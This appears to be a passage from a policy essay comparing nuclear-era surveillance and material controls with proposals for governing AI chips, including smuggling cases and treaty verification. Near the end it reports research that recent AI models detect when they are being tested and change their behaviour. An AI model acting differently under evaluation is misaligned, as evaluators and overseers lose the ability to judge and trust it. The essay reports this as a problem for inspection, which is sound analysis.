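A foreign scientist whom a spy agency watches in secret has hardly consented to it. One could argue that he accepted the risk by working on a bomb his government had promised not to build, since he could expect other governments to take an interest. That argument is reasonable for Fakhrizadeh, who led such a project for years, but less so for a junior technician who may not know what the work is for. At Y-12, a wartime American enrichment plant, only about 100 of more than 22,000 workers would have known that they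 were handling uranium, according to its historian, Ray Smith. Even a scientist who expects to be watched has not agreed to it, and spies may keep a file on him after he changes jobs.

The law also treats cleared workers, ordinary Americans and foreigners abroad very differently. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a security clearance, so a worker who loses one can ask for an internal review but has little hope in court. An ordinary American has more protection on paper, because the police usually need a warrant to search her home. A foreigner abroad has almost none, because the court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not cover a non-resident foreigner's property outside the United States.

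These protections can be strong when a case reaches court. The FBI suspected Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, of spying for the Soviet Union, but its illegal eavesdropping and break-ins ruled out a trial, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. Under mass monitoring, few people would get to court, because most would not learn that anyone had looked at their data.

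Vetting costs more per person than mass monitoring but less in total. A full American background investigation for a Top Secret clearance costs more than $5,000, or about $1,000 a year if investigators repeat it every five years. At today's price, vetting the 66,510 people in the reliability programme in 1990 would cost about $67 million a year. Vetting 300 million people the same way would cost about $300 billion a year. A government that wanted to watch everyone would have to use cheaper methods, such as cameras or phone records, and would know less about each person.

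### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a test catches 80 percent of would-be thieves of nuclear material and wrongly flags 5 percent of everybody else. These figures are invented.

| | Nuclear workers | General population |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10,000 | 300 million |
| Would-be thieves | 2 | 50 |
| Thieves flagged | 1.6 | 40 |
| Honest people flagged | About 500 | About 15 million |
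| People flagged for each thief caught | About 310 | About 375,000 |

In both groups, nearly everyone the test flags is innocent. But the employer of 10,000 workers can interview all 500 people flagged. If each case takes an investigator two days, four or five investigators could finish in a year. Interviewing the 15 million people flagged in the larger group in the same time would take about 136,000 investigators, roughly ten times the number of special agents in the FBI.

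The employer also has more information and more control. It knows which vaults a worker entered and can compare this with the material accounts, and it can move him to other duties while it makes inquiries. An investigator who questions a stranger because of his phone records has no vault entries or material accounts to check, and cannot suspend him from his job.

Suppose the interview is as accurate as the first test and makes its mistakes independently. It would reduce the 500 workers to about 26, probably including at least one thief. The 15 million would fall to 750,000, including 32 thieves, and a third round would still leave about 37,500. These estimates are optimistic, because an honest man with large debts may look suspicious every time. To produce only 500 false alarms in the whole population, the first test could wrongly flag no more than one honest person in 600,000.

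Testing the small group also casts suspicion on about 500 honest workers, and there is a 36 percent chance that the test misses at least one of the two thieves.

### Secret towns

Nuclear security measures have sometimes covered many people outside the profession. According to the blog Restricted Data, Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Y-12 stood, grew to about 75,000 people during the Second World War and appeared on no official map. Tim Gawne of Oak Ridge National Laboratory writes that it had a fence, a curfew, armed guards at every entrance and its own military intelligence force.

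Some residents informed on others. Smith tells of a reunion where a man said he had been given blank cards to record anything he heard people say about the project, who said it and where. He posted them to the "ACME Finance Company", and had to send a blank one if he heard nothing all week. When he asked whether anyone else had done this, about half the room raised their hands. This is only an anecdote, and people at a reunion are not a fair sample of a town. But Brain Pickings' *The Girls of Atomic City* (2013), a book review, also mentions women at Oak Ridge whose task was to report on one another.

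At Los Alamos, censors read all personal mail from December 1943, and security staff listened to some long-distance calls. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the area only in emergencies, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. The Army also opened mail at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, Linn's Stamp News reports.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later claimed that the scientists had asked for the censorship. McClenahan's *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos* also quotes a physicist who did not mind it because the country was at war. But even if Groves was right, the scientists could not consent on behalf of their families or the friends who wrote to them.

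This surveillance caught many careless people. Agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). In one case, agents traced Southern ministers' sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, each gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb. Fuchs handed papers to a courier in person, so reading his mail would not have revealed them.

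Targeted investigation did better. In 1943, agents identified employees of the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley who were passing information to the Soviet Union through local communists. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted some into harmless posts where it could watch them, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

Targeted investigation could also hurt people outside the profession. Oppenheimer, under pressure from Groves, named his friend Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French literature, as a go-between for Soviet spies. Chevalier lost his university post, although the National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that he passed on any secrets. The security office at Oak Ridge also kept files with no obvious connection to guarding uranium. According to the National Archives' *RG 326*, its records from 1942 to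 1962 include bulletins on the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights group, and evaluations of Japanese American students at Berkeley.

The Soviet Union enclosed far more people, and for much longer. It built ten closed cities for its nuclear weapons industry, left them off maps and gave them postal code names such as Arzamas-16. By the early 1990s, roughly 700,000 people lived in them, including teachers, shop assistants and children. Outsiders needed a pass, and the security police had to approve visits even by close relatives. In the first years of Chelyabinsk-40, the site of the first Soviet plutonium plant, most residents could not leave even for a holiday. People in the closed cities had better food and housing than other Soviet citizens, and many wanted to keep the fences after 1991, partly because they kept out crime. Russia still restricts entry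 to these cities.

Even the closed cities held only about one Soviet citizen in 400. The state watched most of these residents because they lived near people who could steal or design a bomb, though they could not have done either themselves.

### Radiation checks at Muslim sites

The United States later searched for nuclear material among people with no connection to the industry. *Nuclear Monitoring of Muslims Done Without Search Warrants* (Kaplan, 2005) revealed that federal teams had secretly measured radiation at more than a hundred mosques, homes, businesses and warehouses in and around Washington, and had done the same in at least five other cities. Kaplan reported that the programme began in early 2002 and that, at its peak, three vehicles in Washington checked 120 sites a day, nearly all of them Muslim. In many cases, investigators went onto private property without a warrant. Some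 who questioned whether this was legal said they had been threatened with losing their jobs.

Officials did not deny the programme. They said they chose sites based on intelligence, not religion or ethnicity, according to Religion Clause's *Mosques Secretly Checked For Radiation* (2005). In the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Monitors for Radiation at Some Mosques*, a Justice Department spokesman said al-Qaeda clearly intended to obtain such weapons. He said the teams sampled the air only in places open to the public, and had also done so at events such as the 2004 political conventions. Another official said the tests were so frequent that asking a court for approval each time would be impractical.

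Muslim leaders objected that the programme gave them fewer rights than other Americans. They cited *Kyllo v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2001 that police needed a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house from outside. The government could reply, with some truth, that a heat sensor picks up ordinary domestic life, while a radiation detector is meant to detect only something dangerous. But radiation detectors also react to harmless sources, including patients who have recently had radioactive iodine for thyroid disease, so an alarm can reveal that someone in the building is ill.

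The teams found no bombs. In a passage reproduced by CAIR, a Muslim civil liberties group, one source told Kaplan that there had been "a lot of false positives, and one or two were alarming". The searches may still have been reasonable, since officials may have had good reasons for suspicions that turned out to be wrong. If they had such reasons for each site, this was targeted investigation on a large scale, but specific leads on 120 places a day would be surprising. The choice of sites makes the programme look more like routine monitoring of a religious minority, even though the instruments measured only radiation.

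### Why the watched group usually stayed small

The teams were mainly looking for "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material and need no fissile material. Thousands of hospitals, factories and building sites use suitable material, so an investigator looking for a dirty bomb can't begin with the staff of a few plants.

Fissile material comes from a few expensive plants, most of which belong to governments or their contractors. Because there are so few employers, a worker who loses his certificate can't easily find the same work elsewhere, and one office can keep a fairly complete list of the people with access.

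Most of these plants are also hard to hide. Once a government knows where a plant is, it can check the people who enter without monitoring the rest of the country. Even a centrifuge plant, which is easier to conceal, needs specialised staff and suppliers. Governments therefore had no practical need to watch everyone, though this did not prevent the excesses at Oak Ridge or in the closed cities.

### A comparison with dangerous pathogens

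In the United States, anyone who wants to work with listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin, must first pass an FBI check. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, reported that 8,902 people at 230 registered organisations had approval at the end of 2024. It granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country illegally.

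The 18 made up about 0.4 percent of those decisions, far below the share of staff whom American commanders removed from nuclear duties each year. This is probably because the FBI check is only an electronic search of records. It can find a conviction or an immigration problem, but nobody interviews the applicant's commander or watches her at work. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents must also assess whether the applicant is suitable, and keep doing so.

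The watched group is small here too, but dangerous material is harder to confine to it. Someone who steals a trace of anthrax can grow more, which a plutonium thief cannot do. The theft would leave no measurable gap in the stock, so material accountancy offers much less protection. Anthrax also occurs in soil, and companies can make DNA to order. Vetting laboratory staff therefore covers one important route to a biological weapon, but other routes may bypass registered laboratories.

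### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Bostrom thinks screening laboratory staff could significantly reduce the risk in the first years after a dangerous discovery, while using the discovery still takes rare skills and equipment. He expects this protection to fade as the technology becomes easier to use. If ordinary people could destroy a city with common materials, as in his "easy nukes" scenario, the people who needed monitoring would no longer be confined to a small profession.

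He argues for watching everyone because he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a population of 300 million, that is more than 300 people. Since their materials would be everywhere, the state would have to notice each of them preparing an attack and intervene in time.

To show what this might involve, Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone must wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send a continuous recording to computers, which pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Assuming a future price of $140 per person a year, he calculates that the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. At that price, covering the world population of 2019 would cost about $1.1 trillion, slightly over 1 percent of that year's world output at market exchange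 rates.

False alarms are a smaller problem for this scheme than they first appear. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of several cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In a population of 300 million with 300 plotters, a test that caught 80 percent of them could therefore put 24,000 innocent people in prison, or one person in 12,500. A test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of people would far exceed that limit. But the tag monitors actions, which are better evidence than a person's background, and an officer could dismiss most alerts quickly. If each wearer set off one false alert a year and each alert took five minutes to clear, about 14,000 full-time officers could handle them all.

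The preparations might not look unusual, which is a harder problem. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a glazier would handle the ingredients every working day. Bostrom acknowledges that whether the scheme is feasible depends on details like this.

He also argues that waiting for clear proof of danger could be fatal. A blogger might publish an easy method tomorrow, leaving only days or hours to respond, while the surveillance system would take years to build. One option is to build it beforehand and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that even an idle system could make oppression more likely. He does not say that the benefits outweigh the harms, most of which his article deliberately leaves aside.

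*Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (Leong, 2020) started a forum debate in which an information science student argued that a surveillance system meant only for weapons of mass destruction would soon cover conventional terrorism and then much else. The civil rights bulletins at Oak Ridge support her fear, since even an office created to protect atomic secrets took an interest in lawful politics. She added that people who feel watched avoid anything others might disapprove of, even if the official rules allow it.

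She preferred narrower records, such as those American gun dealers must keep of their sales, and suggested similar ones for companies that make DNA. She admitted that this would not work for cyberweapons, which people can write on any computer. Leong replied that gun records are good enough when a killer can murder a hundred people, but might not be when he can murder a million. Both points seem right. Sales records help only if the weapon requires something that few people buy, and "easy nukes" would not require anything like that.

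Another objection is that surveillance could create the enemies it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to hate humanity, so heavier policing could increase the number of people willing to destroy humanity. He proposes trying to deradicalise such people.

Bostrom's estimates suggest that surveillance may change the risk of catastrophe only modestly, whether it reduces or increases the number of would-be destroyers. He thinks halving that number would cut the risk by about 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many it would take to cause a catastrophe. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within any of six powers of ten, halving the group changes the outcome in about 5 percent of cases (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 6). By the same reasoning, surveillance that doubled the group would add about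 5 percentage points to the risk, although it would still gravely harm the people it oppressed.

Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies so that governments can steer away from the dangerous ones before anyone has to police their use. This would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera. But a would-be attacker could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies, so its makers would have to decide whom to trust with it.

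## What the nuclear record implies for controlling chokepoints alone

In 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by 1964. Five countries had them that year, and nine have them now. The case for copying nuclear controls for another technology depends first on how much of this success the controls produced.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

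In a chapter published by the libertarian Cato Institute, the political scientist John Mueller gives the controls little credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks most governments that considered the bomb decided it was dangerous, distasteful, costly and likely to anger their neighbours. His main example is Canada, which could easily have built one by the 1960s and didn't try. He says Italy and Norway never considered it, while Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan began pursuing one and then stopped.

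Lack of desire explains well why Canada has no bomb, but it cannot explain Iraq or Libya, whose leaders plainly wanted one and never got it. For such cases, Mueller borrows political scientist Jacques Hymans's argument that badly run governments find nuclear weapons very hard to make. This fits Libya, which struggled to assemble the centrifuges it bought from A.Q. Khan, better than it fits Pakistan and North Korea.

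Alliances are another explanation. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so they had less reason to build their own. But Britain and France, which belonged to the same alliance as West Germany, still built nuclear weapons.

The superpowers also put pressure on their allies. In the mid-1970s, the United States threatened the relationship on which South Korea's defence depended, and so made it give up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. Mueller accepts that the nuclear powers' hostility explains some of the restraint, though he thinks the Canadian example matters more.

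A superpower can press an ally to stop weapons work only if it knows about it. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, spent years telling the CIA about the institute's secret weapons work. He left for the United States in January 1988, and the Americans then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. Superpower pressure is an alternative to guarding material as an explanation for nonproliferation, but in Taiwan that pressure depended on an informant.

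The effect of norms is the hardest to assess. About 190 states belong to the NPT, and a government that breaks the treaty risks becoming an outcast. Sweden worked towards a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, then gave up and signed. But governments that have lost interest in the bomb are the most likely to sign, so a signature may show that a state had already changed its mind.

No one can divide the credit precisely among these causes. Controls on material could matter only for countries that wanted a bomb, and they often delayed those countries without stopping them. Watching people had the same limit, since an informant in Canada, which was not seeking a bomb, would have had nothing to report. Terrorists, too, may have made little progress partly because few of them tried. Mueller adds that a group trying to buy stolen uranium would have to pay off several insiders and brokers, any of whom might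 betray it. That risk deters such groups only if the authorities are ready to listen to an informer.

This is a problem for anyone who applies the record to artificial intelligence (AI). Nuclear controls had to restrain a few determined governments while most of the others restrained themselves. Advanced AI is useful for nearly everything, and most large governments and many companies want it, so controls on AI could rely less on self-restraint.

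### When guarding a thing could be enough

Controlling a scarce input could work without anyone watching people if five conditions held. Builders must need the input, or guarding it won't stop them. Inspectors must be able to measure it, or they will need someone to tell them that some is missing. It must be impossible to copy, because otherwise one leak defeats the guards for good. States must be unable to make it in secret, or somebody will have to find the hidden plant. And few people must handle it, because in a large group some will probably be dishonest.

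| Condition | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The input is necessary | Yes, for every known type of nuclear weapon | Yes, for training the leading models, but in falling numbers |
| Inspectors can measure it | Well in sealed items, badly in large liquid stocks | Chips are easy to count, but their use is harder to check |
| It is hard to copy | Yes | Yes for chips, no for trained models |
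| It is hard to make in secret | Yes for reactors, less so for centrifuge plants | Yes, at present |
| Few insiders handle it | Tens of thousands, mostly at known sites | Few companies make chips, but a great many own them |

Fissile material meets two of the conditions, because every bomb requires it and nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium. It partly fails the others, and governments made up for much of the shortfall by watching people. They used informants and spies to find hidden plants, and vetting to reduce the risk from insiders.

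Even the best example of a chokepoint was therefore not enough on its own. Another input might work better, and some writers think AI chips could.

### Proposals for chips

Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips running together for months. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat these chips as the counterpart of fissile material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical controls, gives the usual reasons for controlling computing power, or "compute". Large training runs use enough electricity to be noticed, governments can deny people the chips, and engineers can count the calculations. Algorithms and data have none of these advantages.

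The simplest proposal is a register that records who owns each chip and where it is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes combining a register with checks on buyers and proof of a chip's location after its sale. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check the chips against the register, as IAEA inspectors check fuel assemblies against a plant's records.

Inspectors would also want to know what the chips were doing. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. At that rate, an inspector would misjudge about 50 of every 1,000 computing jobs. The data centre operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work.

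Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a more drastic fallback in *d/acc* (2025). He would prefer to rely on legal liability for harm, but if he became convinced that this was too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Every industrial AI chip would contain a small trusted component that let it run only if it received a signature each week from each of three international bodies. At least one of them would have no military ties. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

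The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the three bodies could not switch off a rival's machines and leave a friend's running. They would not need to know who owned a chip or what it was computing. Buterin mentions Bostrom's "freedom tag", a camera that everyone would wear, as an example of the centralised control he wants to avoid. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he takes seriously the dangers of both uncontrolled AI and a world government that uses AI to make itself permanent.

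Buterin's plan is the purest chokepoint strategy proposed, and it would spare chip users almost all monitoring, though some other people would still need to be watched. A dishonest engineer could leave a flaw in the trusted component, and a factory manager could make a batch without it. The officials who hold the signing keys would have as much power over the world's data centres as a missile crew has over its missiles, and governments would surely want to vet them. The requirement for three signatures works like the two-person rule. The monitoring would cover perhaps only a few thousand people, most of whom would know about it when they took the job.

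The main difficulty is time, because the controls a treaty would need most are generally the least ready. Ansari judges that meters for counting calculations inside a chip need more research, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop them. Putting them into enough of the world's chips would take about four more years. In the meantime, other countries may learn to make advanced chips themselves.

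### How many chips are enough

The IAEA's significant quantity gives inspectors a fixed target. The nearest thing in AI law is a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A rough estimate shows how many chips that means. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

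**10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2,900 chips**

The leading models take far more than this, but the example shows why chips are harder to find than a plutonium reactor. Chips emit no radiation that would give them away, and 2,900 H100s would draw about 4 megawatts, including cooling. That is far less than the heat such a reactor gives off, though more power than a centrifuge plant needs. Training a smaller model can be harder to spot than running centrifuges. Training BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, or an average of 0.15 megawatts.

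The number of chips needed for a given job also falls as researchers find better algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a job that took 2,900 chips would take about 1,000 a year later and 360 after two years. Weapons designers also learned to use less plutonium, but physics sets a minimum of a few kilograms, and nobody has found a comparable limit for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that experts lower the threshold regularly, which would keep it accurate but bring more and more chip owners under the rules.

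By the same estimate, if Buterin's lock cut computing power by 90 percent, better algorithms would make up for the loss in about 27 months. For a 99 percent cut, they would take about 53 months. It would probably take longer, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Buterin himself calls the lock a temporary stopgap, and expects that anything possible on a supercomputer will be possible on a laptop about five years later. If chips also doubled in speed every two years, the job that takes 2,900 chips would need about three after five years, so his guess of five years is only slightly too short.

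Trained models are a bigger problem than chips because their weights, the numbers that make up a model, fit on ordinary storage devices. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* makes hardware a core tool of control because software spreads easily and costs almost nothing to reproduce. This is a good reason to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once someone has stolen the weights, guarding the chips that produced them is about as useful as guarding Urenco's centrifuges after Khan had copied the drawings. The theft of weights may be worse, because Khan's customers still had to build a plant, while a thief with the weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

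### How the smuggling cases began

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there is already some evidence about how chip controls work. Ansari points out that the controls rely on someone being able to check what happens to a chip after its sale and notice when a buyer sends it on through another country, but provide no way to do either.

Federal prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China through Thailand. *'Do Not Mention China'* (Lucas, 2026) describes the criminal complaint. The three, who are presumed innocent, allegedly tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of Thai companies, and 600 of the servers contained restricted chips. When a seller wanted more details about the customer, English allegedly replied that he had faked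 those details weeks before. The purchases fell through by February 2024.

According to the complaint, Nvidia and the server manufacturer Super Micro tipped off the authorities. The case therefore began with suspicious buyers. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* says the buyers had been trying to buy from a hardware company in California, and Nvidia says they never received any of its chips. Someone also reported a suspicion in the case of Asher Karni's spark gaps, but here the sellers did so themselves, early enough to prevent the sale.

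In August 2025, Reuters reported that American agents had also hidden location trackers in some chip shipments. But they tracked only shipments already under investigation, according to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carried the story. This means the agents suspected someone before they tracked the chips. Fortune (2025) notes that American law enforcement has used trackers in this way for decades.

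A much larger case shows how counting can go wrong. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 for three men who arranged to send them on to China. About $510 million worth went there within a few weeks in spring 2025. At the price in the Zheng case, and with eight chips to a server, those servers would have held about 18,000 chips, six times the 2,900 in the estimate above.

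When the manufacturer came to audit the servers, it allegedly found thousands of dummies, non-working copies in the right boxes. The conspirators used some of them again to prepare for a visit by Commerce Department inspectors. A surveillance camera recorded one of the men, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto these dummies. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges, and the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement how the investigation started.

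Better inspection would have helped here. IAEA inspectors measure a sample of containers because they don't trust labels, and a chip inspector could do the same by plugging in a sample of servers. By the IAEA's formula, if 100 of 1,000 servers are fake, testing 23 gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake. If all are fake, testing one is enough. The case is therefore poor evidence that inspecting chips can't work, but it does show that the people who present the chips for inspection may be the ones who sold them, and that a manufacturer's own senior staff can come under suspicion.

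Other smugglers have used false names. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Texas businessman investigated in Operation Gatekeeper pleaded guilty to smuggling after he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* announced another such arrest on 1 October 2026.

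Chipmaking tools and designs also leak. Fortune (2026) reports that Applied Materials received a $252 million penalty for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, admitted that its employees had passed sensitive technology to a Chinese university. The American government believes the university builds supercomputers that help simulate nuclear explosions.

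### Agreements that rely on people

Some recent proposals for AI treaties would check people as well as hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to check that others are keeping an agreement. Three use security features in AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on personnel, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The idea is that a government might defeat one or two of these methods but would struggle to defeat all six.

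*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes limiting the size of training runs, tracking chips, and banning research that advances towards AI far more capable than humans or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban is included because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. If a better algorithm can do the work of a thousand chips, a treaty that doesn't cover algorithms will not last.

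Inspectors can't count ideas, so a ban on research has to involve researchers. The proposal's tools include interviews and whistleblower protection, and governments would need to know roughly who could do the forbidden work. A plan to control chips would then extend to watching a profession, which comes close to the tracking of scientists that Barnard and colleagues feared in 1946. It would still fall far short of mass monitoring, since few people can improve the leading AI models.

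The nuclear record partly supports such measures. An engineer's defection helped inspectors understand Iraq's magnets, and Chang's reports helped end Taiwan's programme. Each source fled to a foreign country that wanted the information. Interviews worked much better in South Africa, whose government wanted them to succeed, than in Iraq. Whistleblower clauses would probably protect a company's employee in a democracy much better than a scientist in a secret state laboratory.

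Outsiders have already begun to work inside AI companies without a treaty. *An update on independent evaluators*, published by Anthropic on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in mid-November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

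These evaluators have one advantage over the inspectors who visited Iraq in the 1980s, because someone who works in a building every day may hear about a project that is missing from the official list. The board of 1946 wanted the Authority's engineers to visit reactors as technical advisers for the same reason. But the companies invited the evaluators and set the terms of their access, so a company that wanted to hide a dangerous project could limit or withdraw its invitation. IAEA inspectors also depend on consent, but a state that throws them out breaks a treaty and has to answer to other governments.

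### Three views of what chips can do

Hardly anyone argues that controlling chips would be enough permanently. Buterin's lock comes closest to relying on chips alone, because it would need almost no information about users. Aguirre also puts hardware at the centre of his plans. The nuclear record counts against relying on hardware alone, since Iraq and Iran both built secret enrichment plants that nuclear material accounting did not reveal.

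Supporters of chip controls can fairly reply that hidden production is much less likely with chips than with enriched uranium. A state can enrich uranium in a building that resembles a warehouse, but only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, and the machines they use are extremely hard to build. If every new chip came with a working lock, smuggling would also matter less. For a few years, chips might therefore be a better chokepoint than uranium ever was. But the locks don't exist yet, millions of chips without them are already in use, and the smuggling cases all involve such unlocked chips.

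*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that chip controls need some monitoring of buyers and insiders. It would make sellers check who their customers are, much as catch-all rules made exporters ask about the end user. Ansari describes a similar requirement for cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to verify a large customer's identity, owners and stated purpose without looking at its data. A customer could evade this by splitting a job among several companies, so the companies would have to share some customer information.

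This is the view the nuclear record supports best, because it describes what governments did with nuclear technology. The Zheng case also supports it, since the sellers' checks stopped the sale. The approach works only while the watched group is small. Few companies want 3,000 chips, so an investigator can look into all of them. If 30 chips were enough, the buyers would include many universities and ordinary businesses, and false alarms would multiply, as they do in any test of a large population. The Khan case also shows that governments may know about a dangerous trader for decades and still not act.

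The most pessimistic view is that chip controls only postpone much wider monitoring. Bostrom doubts that screening laboratory staff would protect anyone for long, which lends some support to this view. The former official thedavidsj, who opposes strict chip controls, has a similar worry about monitoring chip users.

Eighty years of nuclear controls have not led governments to watch everyone. The closed Soviet cities were an extreme case, and the Soviet government watched its citizens for many other reasons. But this history is weak evidence about AI, because a bomb in 2026 takes roughly as much fissile material as one in 1956, so governments could keep watching the same few sites. If a dangerous model could ever run on a home computer, there would be no such sites, and a government that wanted to stop people using it would have to inspect their computers.

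Buterin accepts that chip controls only buy time but still rejects the conclusion. He would use the time to build defences, such as air filters and quick vaccines against engineered diseases, and software that is much harder to hack. If these worked, it would matter less who had a dangerous model. This idea can't be tested against nuclear history, because nobody has found a reliable defence against a nuclear bomb. Building defences is the most attractive way out of the dilemma, but it depends on defence improving faster than attack, and nobody knows whether it will.

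### Where the comparison breaks down

Hatz lists common objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies do much of the AI research, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. A state that gives up enriching uranium can still buy reactor fuel, but one without AI chips may fall behind in medicine and industry as well as in weapons. Countries restricted by chip controls therefore have to give up more. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because it can also show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

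Inspecting AI models also differs from inspecting plutonium, which does not react to being measured. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent AI models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. An evaluator with full access to a model may therefore still misjudge it. This strengthens the case for talking to the people who trained the model, though they may have misjudged it too.

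The comparison with nuclear controls may be least favourable on politics. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. According to research that Hatz reviews, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. Buterin objects to export controls for a related reason. He thinks they rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other, and he would rather limit everyone equally. Today's chip controls are American rules directed mainly at China, and China has no reason to help enforce them. Chinese officials who learn of a smuggler are therefore unlikely to report him, so American investigators need other sources.
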